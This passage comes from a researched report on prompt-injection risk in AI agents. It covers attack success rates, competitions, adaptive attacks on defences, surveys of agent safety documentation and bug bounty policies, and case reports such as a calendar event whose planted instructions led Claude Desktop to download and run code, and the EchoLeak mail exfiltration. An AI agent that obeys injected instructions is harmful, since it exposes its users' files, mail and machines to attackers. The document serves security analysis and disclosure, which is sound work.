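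Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from late September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but adds that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. The Fable 5.2 card also has a section on prompt injection, which Mowshowitz (2026) covers in the review *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

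For Google's newer models, outsiders have published some of the figures missing from the early comparison. In Anthropic's card, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate of any model from another company, at 9.2% within 15 attempts; most of the others were between 24% and 53%. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, includes successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor says no other known benchmark does. PromptArmor sells security services and benefits from finding weaknesses, and Anthropic benefits from a chart that shows Claude ahead. Both results still show buyers that attacks on Google's models can work.

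### Competitions and adaptive attackers

A developer's own testers may miss the same weaknesses the developer missed. Public competitions bring in people with other ideas and pay them for attacks that work. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents. More than 60,000 attempts, about 3.3%, made an agent break its rules.

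*How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition focused on indirect injection, in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of its final answer. The second requirement makes the test more realistic, because the mail agent's owner would probably read only that answer and not the individual steps. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

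Agents may have improved between the competitions despite the similar overall rates, because the tasks and rules differed and participants could focus on whichever targets seemed promising. A competition rate also includes every clumsy first try. When Gray Swan tested Opus 4.5 with attacks it considered very strong, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. That is about nine times the model's competition rate.

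Reusing successful attacks from a competition in a benchmark creates another distortion. Participants tailor their attacks to the models in the competition, so those models tend to do worse on the benchmark than models that weren't included. Anthropic now leaves out models that the competitors targeted. This makes the comparison fairer, but the remaining models are tested only against attacks designed for other models, and a real attacker could design new ones for them.

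In *The attacker moves second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences included special prompts, extra training and filters. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search and learning as well as people, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In a competition with over 500 participants, human attackers beat all the defences they faced.

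The original figures may have been accurate, but they measured how the defences handled existing attacks, and an attacker who knows about a defence can look for something it doesn't catch. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers more time and feedback than most criminals would have, so the 90% figure doesn't predict what would happen to the mail agent either. Still, anyone who reads that a new filter stops 99% of known attacks also needs to know how it performed when somebody tried to beat that particular filter.

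Anthropic's coding test falls between these two extremes. Gray Swan trained its attacker on the same 40 scenarios later used in the test, which gave the attacker an advantage few outsiders would have. However, Gray Swan trained it against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged against the new ones. Gray Swan has since built a stronger attacker, with longer training and more varied attacks. Anthropic regards it as more demanding than any realistic threat but plans to use it as its main coding test, so future attack success rates could rise even if the models improve.

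### From one attempt to many

An attacker who fails once can send another email. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

`1 − (1 − p)^n`

The term in brackets is the chance that one attempt fails. Raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* attempts fail, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one works. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about a 63% chance in 100. Willison distrusts filters that catch 95% of attacks for this reason.

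The published results allow a check on the formula, because some tests report both the rate for a single attempt and the result of many:

| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 5, IPI benchmark | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
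| Opus 5, coding with probes | 0.39% | 200 | 54% | 28% |
| Fable 5.1, coding with probes | 2.05% | 200 | 98% | 45% |
| Fable 5.1, coding without probes | 9.26% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78% |

The formula's estimate is too high in every row, and the error tends to grow with the number of attempts. The main reason is that *p* varies from one situation to another. Suppose an attack always works on one mailbox in 100 and never on the others. The average success rate is 1%, but sending the email 100 times to every mailbox still compromises only 1% of them. Now suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of compromising a mailbox in one half of the group and no chance in the other half. The average is still 1%, but 100 attempts compromise about 43% of the mailboxes, compared with the 63% given by the formula.

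In general, if attempts are independent within each scenario but scenarios differ in difficulty, putting the average success rate per attempt into the formula gives a result that is too high, or at best correct. Attacks succeed early in the easy scenarios, and further successes there raise the average rate without compromising another scenario. In the hard scenarios, an attacker can fail 200 times because none of their methods work. Attempts that are slight variations on the same idea have a similar effect, since they tend to fail together.

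An attacker who learns from each attempt pushes the result in the opposite direction. If the first email fails but the reply reveals how the agent handled it, the attacker can improve the second. *p* then rises with each attempt, and a formula based on the first attempt gives too low a result. Promptfoo, a company that tests AI applications, found a large effect of this kind when it attacked GPT-5.2, according to VentureBeat. Jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get around a model's rules, succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% of the time in conversations with several turns. Someone who plants text on a web page usually gets less feedback than a user in a conversation, but an attacker can buy the same product and practise on it.

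Developers can interrupt this learning. Anthropic notes that real attackers don't usually know the details of the target system, and that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. If the provider blocks a sender after the third suspicious email, the other 97 of 100 attempts never happen. The formula is therefore reasonable for showing that persistence raises the risk to the mail agent, but unreliable for estimating by how much. The agent's developer would do better to measure what happens after 100 attempts.

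If an attacker sends one email to a million mail agents and the attack has a 1% success rate, the expected number of successes is 10,000, whether or not the agents fail independently. But if most of the agents fail together, the actual number could be far from that average. One version of the email might compromise almost none of them, and the next might compromise hundreds of thousands.

### Injected text on the live web

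Testers supply the attacks in all of these experiments. To find attacks that other people have planted on web pages, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that collects two to three billion pages a month. It looked for known patterns of injected text, used a model to classify the matches, and had people check the classifications. It published the findings in April 2026 as *AI threats in the wild*.

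Much of the text was written to prank AI systems, give them helpful guidance, promote the writer's own site or keep AI agents away, and was not an attack in the usual sense. Google also found malicious text intended to steal data or damage a user's files. Detections of this malicious text rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though most of the attempts were unsophisticated.

That increase is evidence of growing interest, but the percentage alone doesn't show the scale of the problem, because a rise from 100 pages to 132 is 32%, and so is one from 100,000 to 132,000. Three months is also a short period, and one person copying the same text onto many pages could account for much of the change.

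The crawl also covers only public web pages, so it misses attacks that are sent by email, put in shared documents or posted behind a login. Someone planning to steal from one company through its mail agent has little reason to put the text on a public page. A search based on known patterns will also find careless copies of familiar attacks more easily than carefully disguised new ones, so the low sophistication of the attempts may partly reflect what Google was able to detect.

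Malicious text causes harm only if an agent opens the page or message and processes the text, and the model follows it. The agent must also have access to something worth stealing or damaging, and the sandbox, the approval prompt and the other controls must all fail. One email that meets these conditions can do more damage than many planted pages that no agent visits. A crawl shows only that malicious text exists, so the number of pages it finds does not measure harm.

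Researchers' demonstrations are also easy to mistake for harm. PromptArmor carried out the Cowork file theft described earlier as a test, but VentureBeat presented it as a real-world attack that validated the threat. The test is strong evidence that the attack was possible, but no evidence that a criminal had used it or that any customer had lost files.

### Why test rates do not predict losses

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* rightly notes that OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 measure how often attacks succeed in test environments, not the probability of a breach in a working product. To estimate that probability from the test rates, a developer would also need to know how often serious attacks reach its users.

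Suppose a million people use the mail agent, each receives 50 emails a day, and 1% of serious injection attempts succeed, as in testing. If one email in ten million carries such an attempt, there are five attempts a day and one success about every 20 days. If one in ten thousand does, there are 5,000 attempts and 50 successes a day, a thousand times as many with the same success rate. Nobody has published a measurement of injected email that would let the developer choose between these figures.

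Successful attacks also differ in how much harm they do. A test that counts any obedience to the attacker as a successful attack treats a hijacked agent that sends an odd reply to a friend the same as one that forwards a password-reset link. Limits outside the model can reduce the harm without changing how often attacks on the model succeed. With the cap on recipients and the ban on unapproved attachments, the same 50 successes a day would do much less damage.

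The number of attempts would also change with the success rate. Criminals prefer profitable targets, so a product with a high success rate would probably attract more of them. A developer may also respond to better test results by giving the agent more freedom. If a fall in the success rate from 1% to 0.1% persuaded the mail agent's developer to let it send attachments without asking, fewer attacks would succeed, but some of those would now send the tax return to the attacker.

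## Surveys of safety documents and vulnerability reporting policies

Most published attack rates come from a few large companies, so researchers who want to know what is typical have to collect documents from many developers and count what is in them. Staufer and colleagues did this with the safety information on 30 products in the AI Agent Index. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) surveyed the vulnerability reporting policies of 264 AI vendors. These surveys measure what companies publish, so a secure product with little public documentation will look worse than an insecure product with good documentation.

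### Building the AI Agent Index

Staufer and colleagues found 95 candidates by putting research questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They checked the list against other directories of agents and consulted two experts on the Chinese market. To qualify, a product had to work with little supervision, be public, be usable without programming skills and be general-purpose. It also needed some sign of importance, which could be at least 10,000 searches, at least 20,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion, belonged to certain industry groups or had signed certain safety commitments. An agent that only handled email would probably not count as general-purpose, so the counts below describe its larger competitors.

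The researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each product, or 1,350 in all. Eight of the 45 fields concern safety:

- guardrails
- sandboxing
- the kinds of risk the developer evaluated
- the results of its internal safety tests
- testing by third parties
- capability benchmarks
- a bug bounty or disclosure policy
- known incidents

Seven of the researchers divided the work by field instead of by product, so the same person judged, say, sandboxing for all 30 products. A second person reviewed every entry. The researchers used only public information and ran no tests. "None found" meant they had found nothing public, while "None" meant they had confirmed that nothing existed.

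On 12 December 2025 the researchers sent each company its draft entries and asked for corrections by 11 January. The Christmas and New Year holidays probably reduced the number of replies. Only 23% of the companies replied at all, and the researchers received substantive comments on four of the 30 products. A company's silence is therefore only weak evidence that its entry is correct, although a correction form remains open.

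### What the Index found

The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%), compared with about 8% of the other 1,110 fields. Developers say much less about testing than about what their agents do and how much the agents cost.

| Type of product | Products | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise platforms | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
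| Chat agents | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |

The AI Agent Index found no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 products, and found third-party testing for only three: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex. Four products had their own system cards (ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use), although a case study in the same paper counts only two. Of the 13 products with the highest levels of autonomy, those four were the only ones whose developers disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself, according to the index's *Further Details*.

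The gap between chat agents and the rest may depend more on who makes them than on the interface. The chat group includes products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which publish a lot about all their models. Enterprise platforms let a business assemble its own agent, and their developers tend to treat safety as a matter of certificates and data protection. HubSpot, for instance, had an outside firm try to break into its Breeze product but published neither the method nor the results. Seven of the 13 enterprise developers described guardrails that customers can add but documented no sandboxing.

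Perplexity's Comet browser is more worrying because it runs with almost no user involvement once it has a task, and Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation, outside testing or sandboxing for it. Perplexity had published research on stopping prompt injection, but customers still couldn't tell how well Comet itself resisted it.

### What a blank entry proves

A developer with a blank entry may still have run the test. It may have kept the results private, shown them to large customers under a confidentiality agreement, or published them in a language other than English or Mandarin, the two that the researchers covered. The same uncertainty affects comparisons between countries. Only one of the five Chinese developers had a published safety framework, but the researchers note that the others may comply with standards without documenting it publicly.

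Some blanks may be a good sign, because one of the eight safety fields records known incidents. The researchers found incidents or reported security concerns for only eight products, so up to 22 of the 135 blanks could belong to products with nothing to report or to products that nobody has examined.

Filled entries require the same caution, because the Index records whether information exists, not whether it is reassuring. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields. Its incidents entry lists a cyber-espionage campaign, and its safety evaluation entries point to the system card for the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.5, which only partly covers Claude Code's own permissions and tools.

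At the end of 2025, buyers could not use public documents to compare the safety of 30 of the most prominent agents, because most of the products had no published safety documents. Several researchers had spent weeks looking for them, and an ordinary customer would have found less. These findings are now almost a year old, so they may not reflect what any particular developer publishes today.

Eighteen of the 30 products had a bug bounty or a policy for disclosing flaws, more than had published test results. The Index doesn't record what kinds of reports those policies accept, but Piao and colleagues studied that question.

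### Reading 264 vendors' rules

Piao and colleagues took their vendors from product lists in nine AI categories published by Gartner, a market research firm. The lists include model providers, makers of AI apps and coding assistants, and data science platforms. They excluded companies that only put a chatbot on their website. For each vendor, they looked for a reporting policy in the standard file where websites list security contacts, on the main bounty platforms, in web search results and on the vendor's own site.

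Three kinds of search found a reporting channel for 168 of the 264 vendors and none for the other 96 (36%). Of all vendors, 40% paid for reports, 16% had a policy without payment, and 8% offered little more than an email address. A reporter who can't find a channel after all three searches is unlikely to find one at all, so 36% is a fair measure of how often reporters would lack a channel, even if a few of those vendors have an address that the searches missed.

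The researchers then sorted the text of the 168 policies into 15 standard parts, such as scope, rewards and legal protection. Only 48 vendors, or 18% of the full sample, mentioned AI flaws. Piao and colleagues split the AI passages from those policies into 422 pieces and labelled each by theme. Two of them independently labelled the same 100 randomly chosen pieces. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.816 out of a maximum of 1, so the labels don't depend much on who applied them.

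Almost half of the model providers mentioned AI flaws, and only 8% of them had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of data science platforms. The researchers suggest that these platforms may be harder for outsiders to reach and attack than a public chatbot, which would make the gap less serious than it looks.

### Which flaws the rules accept

Vendors were much more willing to accept reports of a flaw when their policies described it by its result, such as access to another customer's data, than when they described it by the technique that caused it.

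| Flaw named in the rules | Vendors that accept it | Vendors that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

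These numbers are small. Ten of the 14 vendors that named prompt injection accept it, a rate of 71%, but the other 250 vendors neither accepted nor excluded it by name. A study of written rules also can't show whether a vendor that appears to accept a flaw rejects most reports of it.

Someone who finds an email that makes the mail agent forward tax documents could report it as a prompt injection, which four vendors exclude by name, or as unauthorised access to a customer's data, which no vendor excludes. The report therefore has a better chance of being accepted if it opens with the stolen documents rather than the wording of the email.

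Vendors most often excluded reports because they showed no measurable effect on security or because the model was behaving as expected. Others cited results they couldn't reproduce, low risk, or the lack of a direct fix.

The size of a vendor's rewards roughly indicates how seriously it takes reports of AI flaws. Piao and colleagues found public information on these rewards for 33 vendors. Twenty paid the same for AI flaws as for ordinary flaws of equal severity, nine usually paid more, and four paid less.

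### Three profiles of vendor

The study divides the vendors into three groups:

- **Proactive** (46 vendors). Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encouraged AI reports and explained what they wanted. Another 29, including Apple and Amazon, added AI products or flaws to their existing lists with little explanation. The remaining eight, including OpenAI at the time, sent AI issues to a separate contact without a reward.
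- **Silent** (115 vendors). Their rules didn't mention AI.
- **Restrictive** (103 vendors). Seven refused AI reports, and 96 had no reporting channel.

"Restrictive" is a harsh word for most of the last group, because a young company that hasn't yet published a security address has not refused anything. Piao and colleagues themselves suggest that many of the 96 are immature.

When a vendor has no AI-specific reporting rules, researchers also can't tell whether it wants reports of AI vulnerabilities. The coding tool Cursor had no such rules, yet its maker fixed a flaw in which a prompt injection let an attacker run code on the user's machine. Another 49 vendors without such rules used bounty platforms that had added AI categories to their submission forms, so a reporter could select "prompt injection" without knowing whether the vendor wanted the report.

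### Incidents, research and the timing of the rules

Piao and colleagues also compared the rules with 320 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures that draws heavily on news reports. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents involving vendors in the sample, but only 5% of the vendors accepted reports of such problems. Like the vendors' rules, papers at the four main security conferences concentrated on technical attacks.

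Vendors may still have the right priorities despite this mismatch. The database overstates the share of visible harms because journalists can easily spot a false news story written by a chatbot, while a mailbox theft may go unnoticed or unreported. Bounties also work best for specific, fixable defects, and no single patch will stop a model from making mistakes.

The claim that vendors acted late is stronger for some flaws than for others. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, and Google and Microsoft became the first vendors to put the problem in scope in 2023. For prompt injection, the study finds a much shorter delay, partly because it dates a note on the subject in Asana's policy to 2020. That date is doubtful because Willison coined the term in September 2022. A vendor that changed its wording late may also have been accepting the same reports for years under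 general rules about stolen data.

### How four companies draw the line

OpenAI's rules changed substantially after the survey. In August 2025, the company held that problems with a model's behaviour were a poor fit for a bounty because they were not flaws it could fix directly. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty alongside its existing security programme, which takes conventional flaws, such as a way to reach data beyond a user's permissions. The safety programme covers abuse that may not meet the definition of a security flaw, and explicitly includes attacker text that hijacks a victim's agent. Staff can move a report between the programmes, so the reporter doesn't have to classify it perfectly.

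Google made a similar change in October 2025, when Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, announced a dedicated programme that combined security and abuse rewards for AI products. The programme pays for reports of "rogue actions". OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives the examples of an injected prompt that gets Google Home to unlock a door and one that summarises all of a person's email and sends the summary to the attacker. The second example is almost the same as the threat to the mail agent. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists a top reward of $20,000, for changing a victim's account or data through a flagship product, so OODA Loop's figure of $30,000 presumably includes bonuses.

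SecurityWeek also reports that prompt injections are out of scope, which seems to contradict those examples. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI products until the change, help explain the difference. They accepted an injection that was invisible to the victim and altered the victim's account, but excluded misleading or forbidden content that users produced in their own sessions. Under this approach, an injection qualifies for a reward if it empties someone's mailbox, but not if it only makes a chatbot say something silly.

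| Company and date of rules | Pays for | Excludes or handles elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Hijacks of a victim's agent that work at least half the time; other agent actions with plausible, material harm | Jailbreaks, apart from occasional private campaigns |
| Google, October 2025 | Rogue actions, data theft, lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment | Jailbreaks and content problems, which go to in-product feedback |
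| Anthropic, August 2025 | Security flaws, and attacks on the model's own safeguards | Varies by programme |
| Microsoft, August 2025 | AI flaws, graded on a separate severity scale | Some types, by severity and effect |

The last two rows come from the survey by Piao and colleagues, and both companies may have changed their rules since. Microsoft had revised its AI rules more often than any other vendor surveyed, mostly to change how it graded reports and how much it paid for them. Anthropic stood out for inviting reports about the safety of Claude itself and for extending its bounty to the safeguards that jailbreaks attack.

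*Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) gives three reasons why Google excludes jailbreaks from its bug bounty. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who typed it. There may be endless variations, which makes it hard to decide who reported one first, and fixing them all may be impossible. The first reason is the best for agents, because it separates users who misuse their own agent from strangers who hijack someone else's. The other two apply almost as well to prompt injection, yet Google pays for prompt injection reports when the harm is serious enough.

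### The 50% threshold

Under OpenAI's safety programme, a hijack must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. Such a rule makes reports easier to check. Brown and Jaycox describe how hard it is to check a report when the same input can produce different results. If staff can't reproduce an attack, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works about once in a hundred tries.

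But OpenAI's threshold measures the company's convenience better than the danger to users. An email that hijacked the mail agent 10% of the time would fall far short of the threshold, yet an attacker who sent it ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

OpenAI could confirm such a flaw without much effort, since testing the email 20 times would give an 88% chance of seeing it work at least once. Measuring the success rate, or checking whether a fix had lowered it, would take many more runs, and a company with thousands of reports has to limit that work.

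The announcement also does not specify the test conditions, so the reporter's choice of user request can determine whether a hijack reaches a 50% success rate. Even an attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% would have a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times if OpenAI ran it ten times.

The threshold determines which hijacks qualify for this category of reward. OpenAI can still fix hijacks that don't qualify, and it considers some other reports case by case. But a researcher who expects no payment may not report the flaw. A partial fix that cut a hijack's success rate from 60% to 40% would also take the flaw out of scope, even though attackers could still use it fairly reliably.

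### What reporters and vendors expect of each other

People who find security flaws normally follow coordinated disclosure, which starts with telling the vendor privately. The vendor commonly has 90 days to fix the flaw before the finder publishes it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, did much to establish this period. Some vendors and researchers agree on more or less time, and laws set separate deadlines for certain reports to authorities.

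Google requires reporters to give it time to fix a flaw as a condition of its rewards, but Brown and Jaycox write that "we buy bugs, not silence". Google doesn't try to control what a reporter eventually publishes, and it often comments on drafts. This is important for agents because users learn so much of what they know about agents' weaknesses from published reports. If a bounty required permanent silence, the people whose mail was at risk would lose that information.

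Piao and colleagues found that 65% of the policies that mentioned AI included a commitment on response times, compared with 31% of those that didn't mention AI. The commitments ranged from replying "within 90 days" to replying as soon as possible. A vendor that takes 90 days to reply uses up a typical disclosure period before any repair begins.

Some vendors name the reporter in an advisory or on a public list, which costs the vendor little. Under Google's older rules, the least serious abuse reports earned a place in a hall of fame instead of money. Public credit may be worth more than a small payment to a student or an independent researcher.

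Legal safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to take legal action against researchers who test its product in good faith and follow its rules. Without it, someone who tests an agent may break the terms of service or laws against unauthorised access. Two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI included such a promise, compared with 18% of those that didn't.

Safe-harbour terms are harder to write for agents because agents act on other people's systems. A researcher who tests a mail agent with a planted email might cause it to email a real stranger or change a record at a company that never agreed to the test. The vendor's promise doesn't bind that company. OpenAI requires anyone testing connections to outside tools to respect the terms of those third parties, and Google's older rules told researchers to target only their own accounts. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) recommends that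 vendors name test environments in their safe-harbour terms. Otherwise, careful researchers will avoid the most dangerous tools, and less careful ones will test them anyway and create legal trouble for everybody.

### Flaws with no version to patch

In ordinary software, a report might state that version 4.1 has a flaw and version 4.2 fixes it. Prompt injection has no equivalent fix. The vendor can retrain the model, add a filter or restrict a tool, but the attack may still work, only less often, or work again after a small change of wording.

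It becomes hard to tell when the vendor has finished the fix. A reporter who waits for a complete fix may wait forever, but publishing the exact text after 90 days lets other people copy it while it still works. One reasonable compromise is to publish the kind of attack, the actions it can cause and the settings that limit the damage, and to withhold the working text for longer. The mail agent's owner would then know to switch off unapproved attachments, and other people would not have a working email to copy.

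Frequent model updates can make valid reports hard to reproduce. Brown and Jaycox note that a flaw can disappear and reappear as a model's training changes. A vendor might test a reported hijack on a newer model than the reporter used, find that it fails, and close the report as invalid. tianpan.co proposes that bounty rules state which model versions and tool settings are in scope and how long a vendor will honour findings against older ones.

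### Flaws that affect several vendors

The developer of a mail agent may license the model from one company, the browser tool from another and the mail connector from a third. Most products in the AI Agent Index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a weakness in one model could affect many agents.

The reporter may not know which model a product uses, and the agent's developer may be unable to retrain that model. The model's provider can reasonably reply that the harm came from a permission that only the agent's developer can remove. Piao and colleagues recommend that an app's developer either forward relevant reports to the model provider or disclose which models the app uses and point reporters to the right policy.

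Reporting a flaw to every affected vendor also has risks. Each additional vendor is another chance for the details to leak, and the first to release a fix may reveal the flaw in the others' products. The vendors also may not do much in response. Piao and colleagues cite an earlier case in which researchers reported an invisible-character attack to several companies with language products, and most of the model providers didn't fix it at the time.

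### Fixes without a CVE

The CVE catalogue developed around software that customers install. A company looks up a flaw's CVE number, finds which of its machines have the affected version, and updates them. When a vendor fixes a flaw on its own servers, customers have nothing to install, so the vendor may see little reason to request a number.

Customers can still need to know about a vulnerability that the vendor has fixed on its own servers. If the mail agent could leak messages from March until a server fix in May, people who used it in those months may want to check their logs and change their passwords. Such vulnerabilities can get a CVE number. EchoLeak, which affected the Copilot service on Microsoft's servers, has one.

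The lack of public disclosure was harder to justify in three other cases. A researcher found that agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub could leak credentials through the tools that connect them to GitHub projects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, all three companies paid for the reports, but none assigned a CVE or published an advisory. Customers can stay on an old version of such a tool, so a fix in the newest version doesn't protect them all, and without a CVE, automated scanners won't flag the old version. Anthropic did revise the security notes in its documentation, but existing customers would see the change only if they reread them.

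The Next Web attributes the omission to the lack of an established framework for agent flaws, but that can't be the whole explanation. The same article mentions three CVEs for another Anthropic tool, which connects models to code repositories. Vendors evidently know how to use the CVE catalogue for agent software, but they seem less sure what to do when a flaw lies partly in a model's behaviour.

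A short list of CVEs is weak evidence that a product is secure. The product may have few flaws, nobody may have looked for them, or the vendor may fix them without requesting CVE identifiers.

### A new reporting system or the existing one

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues argue in *In-house evaluation is not enough* (2025) that AI needs better systems for handling reports from outsiders. Piao and colleagues summarise the proposal as standardised reports, legal protection for researchers and a way to relay reports along the supply chain. Other researchers want such systems to cover bias and misuse as well as security.

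For the mail agent, a standard report could record the model version, the enabled tools, the user's request, the planted text, and the number of attempts and successes. These details would help others reproduce the problem. Brown and Jaycox found that even a clear report with a video was sometimes not enough to do so. A relay would pass the report to the model provider and to other developers who use the same model. Safe harbour would protect the researcher while they gathered the evidence.

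The opposing view is that vendors should judge a flaw by its result. If an attacker can read a customer's mail, the vendor should fix the flaw and pay for the report, whether the cause was SQL injection or prompt injection. Existing rules already cover stolen data and unauthorised actions, and a separate AI process could give vendors an excuse to dismiss serious reports as model quirks. The scope figures support this view, since vendors accept AI flaws most consistently when they define those flaws by result, and Cursor's repair also supports it.

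Piao and colleagues suggest that most vendors hold this view, because 82% have no AI-specific rules. The lack of such rules doesn't establish this, since more than a third of the sample have no reporting rules of any kind, and many others may never have considered the question.

The two sides disagree less about the stolen tax documents than about related issues. Existing rules are enough to establish that document theft triggered by an email is a security flaw. They are much less useful for a flaw that works one time in ten, depends on a model the product's vendor doesn't control, or returns after an update. For example, CVSS rates an attack's complexity but not how often it succeeds, so two hijacks with success rates of 1% and 90% could receive the same score.

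Vendors could add most of the missing pieces to their existing programmes by asking for success counts, naming the model versions covered and agreeing to forward reports. Problems such as bias and misinformation are a stronger argument for a separate system, because they may involve no attacker, no victim's account and no single repair, and a team that handles stolen passwords is poorly suited to judging them.

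## Case reports: how developers answered particular flaw reports

Case reports are the best evidence of how a vendor will treat a particular flaw report, which its written rules don't show. In a case report, a researcher describes what they found, when they told the vendor and what it replied. These accounts can establish that a company refused a report or took five months to fix a flaw. Most come from one side of a disagreement, so their dates are usually more reliable than their judgements about severity.

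### Claude Desktop Extensions

Claude Desktop is Anthropic's app for personal computers. Its extensions connect Claude to other programs and services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to tools. Anthropic distributes the extensions through its marketplace, and users can install them with one click. One extension might let Claude read a calendar, and another might let it run commands on the computer.

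On 9 February 2026 LayerX, a browser security company, published a test that combined these two kinds of extension. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a user who asked Claude to check the latest events in Google Calendar and "take care of it". One event contained plainly worded instructions to download and run code, and Claude followed them. An attacker who added such an event to someone's calendar could have taken over that person's computer. LayerX counted 50 affected extensions with more than 10,000 active users, and gave the flaw a CVSS score of 10 out of 10.

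LayerX blamed the design of Claude's desktop extensions. Unlike Chrome's browser extensions, which run in a sandbox, they had full access to the computer, including its files and stored passwords. Nothing outside the model prevented text from a low-risk source, such as a calendar, from reaching a tool that could run any program. LayerX argued that this should happen only if the user has knowingly agreed to it at least once.

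Anthropic declined to fix the flaw, saying that it "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. The company described the MCP integration as a local development tool and said users choose which tools to run and what to permit. A spokesperson added that the attack works only if a user has deliberately installed these tools and allowed them to run without prompts. Anthropic advised users to be as careful with the tools as with any third-party software.

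There is a good case for this position. People install a command-running tool because they want Claude to run commands, and those who turn off its prompts have removed the check that would have stopped this attack. A rule strict enough to block the attack might also stop Claude from doing jobs that a programmer has listed in a calendar for it to do. LayerX itself accepts that a fix could mean restricting the model's autonomy or redesigning the boundaries between connectors.

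The comparison with third-party software is less convincing. Someone who installs an ordinary program has to decide whether to trust its maker. In LayerX's test, both extensions worked as intended, and the attacker was someone else, who only had to get text into the calendar. The user had agreed to let Claude run commands, but not to let anyone who writes a calendar entry choose them. Checking each extension carefully would not have revealed the problem, because it came from combining them.

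Roy Paz, LayerX's principal security researcher, told Infosecurity Magazine that AI tools need deep access to sensitive data to be useful, but that their providers don't consider themselves responsible when that access leads to harm. He wants a "shared responsibility" model that states who secures each layer. In its reply, Anthropic assigned responsibility for this combination of tools to the user.

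LayerX says no confirmation prompt appeared during the attack, and Anthropic says the user must have turned the prompts off earlier. Both claims can be true. The two companies disagree about how much the user consented to by making that earlier choice.

Under version 3 of the CVSS standard, a score of 10 means that the attack is easy and requires no action by the victim. Counting the user's vague request as an action would lower the score to 9.6 at most, which is still critical. Neither score reflects how many of the 10,000 users had both kinds of extension and had turned off the prompts.

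LayerX's report cites no CVE and mentions no later fix. If the mail agent could also run commands, its owner, who asked it to "answer what you can", would be in the same position as LayerX's user.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's mail and files. heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* explains that Copilot's permission system is supposed to limit each employee to the data that person may see. The EchoLeak flaw made Copilot send an outsider data that Copilot itself had permission to read. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how a single email got past several defences, including Microsoft's filter for injected prompts, without the victim having to click anything.

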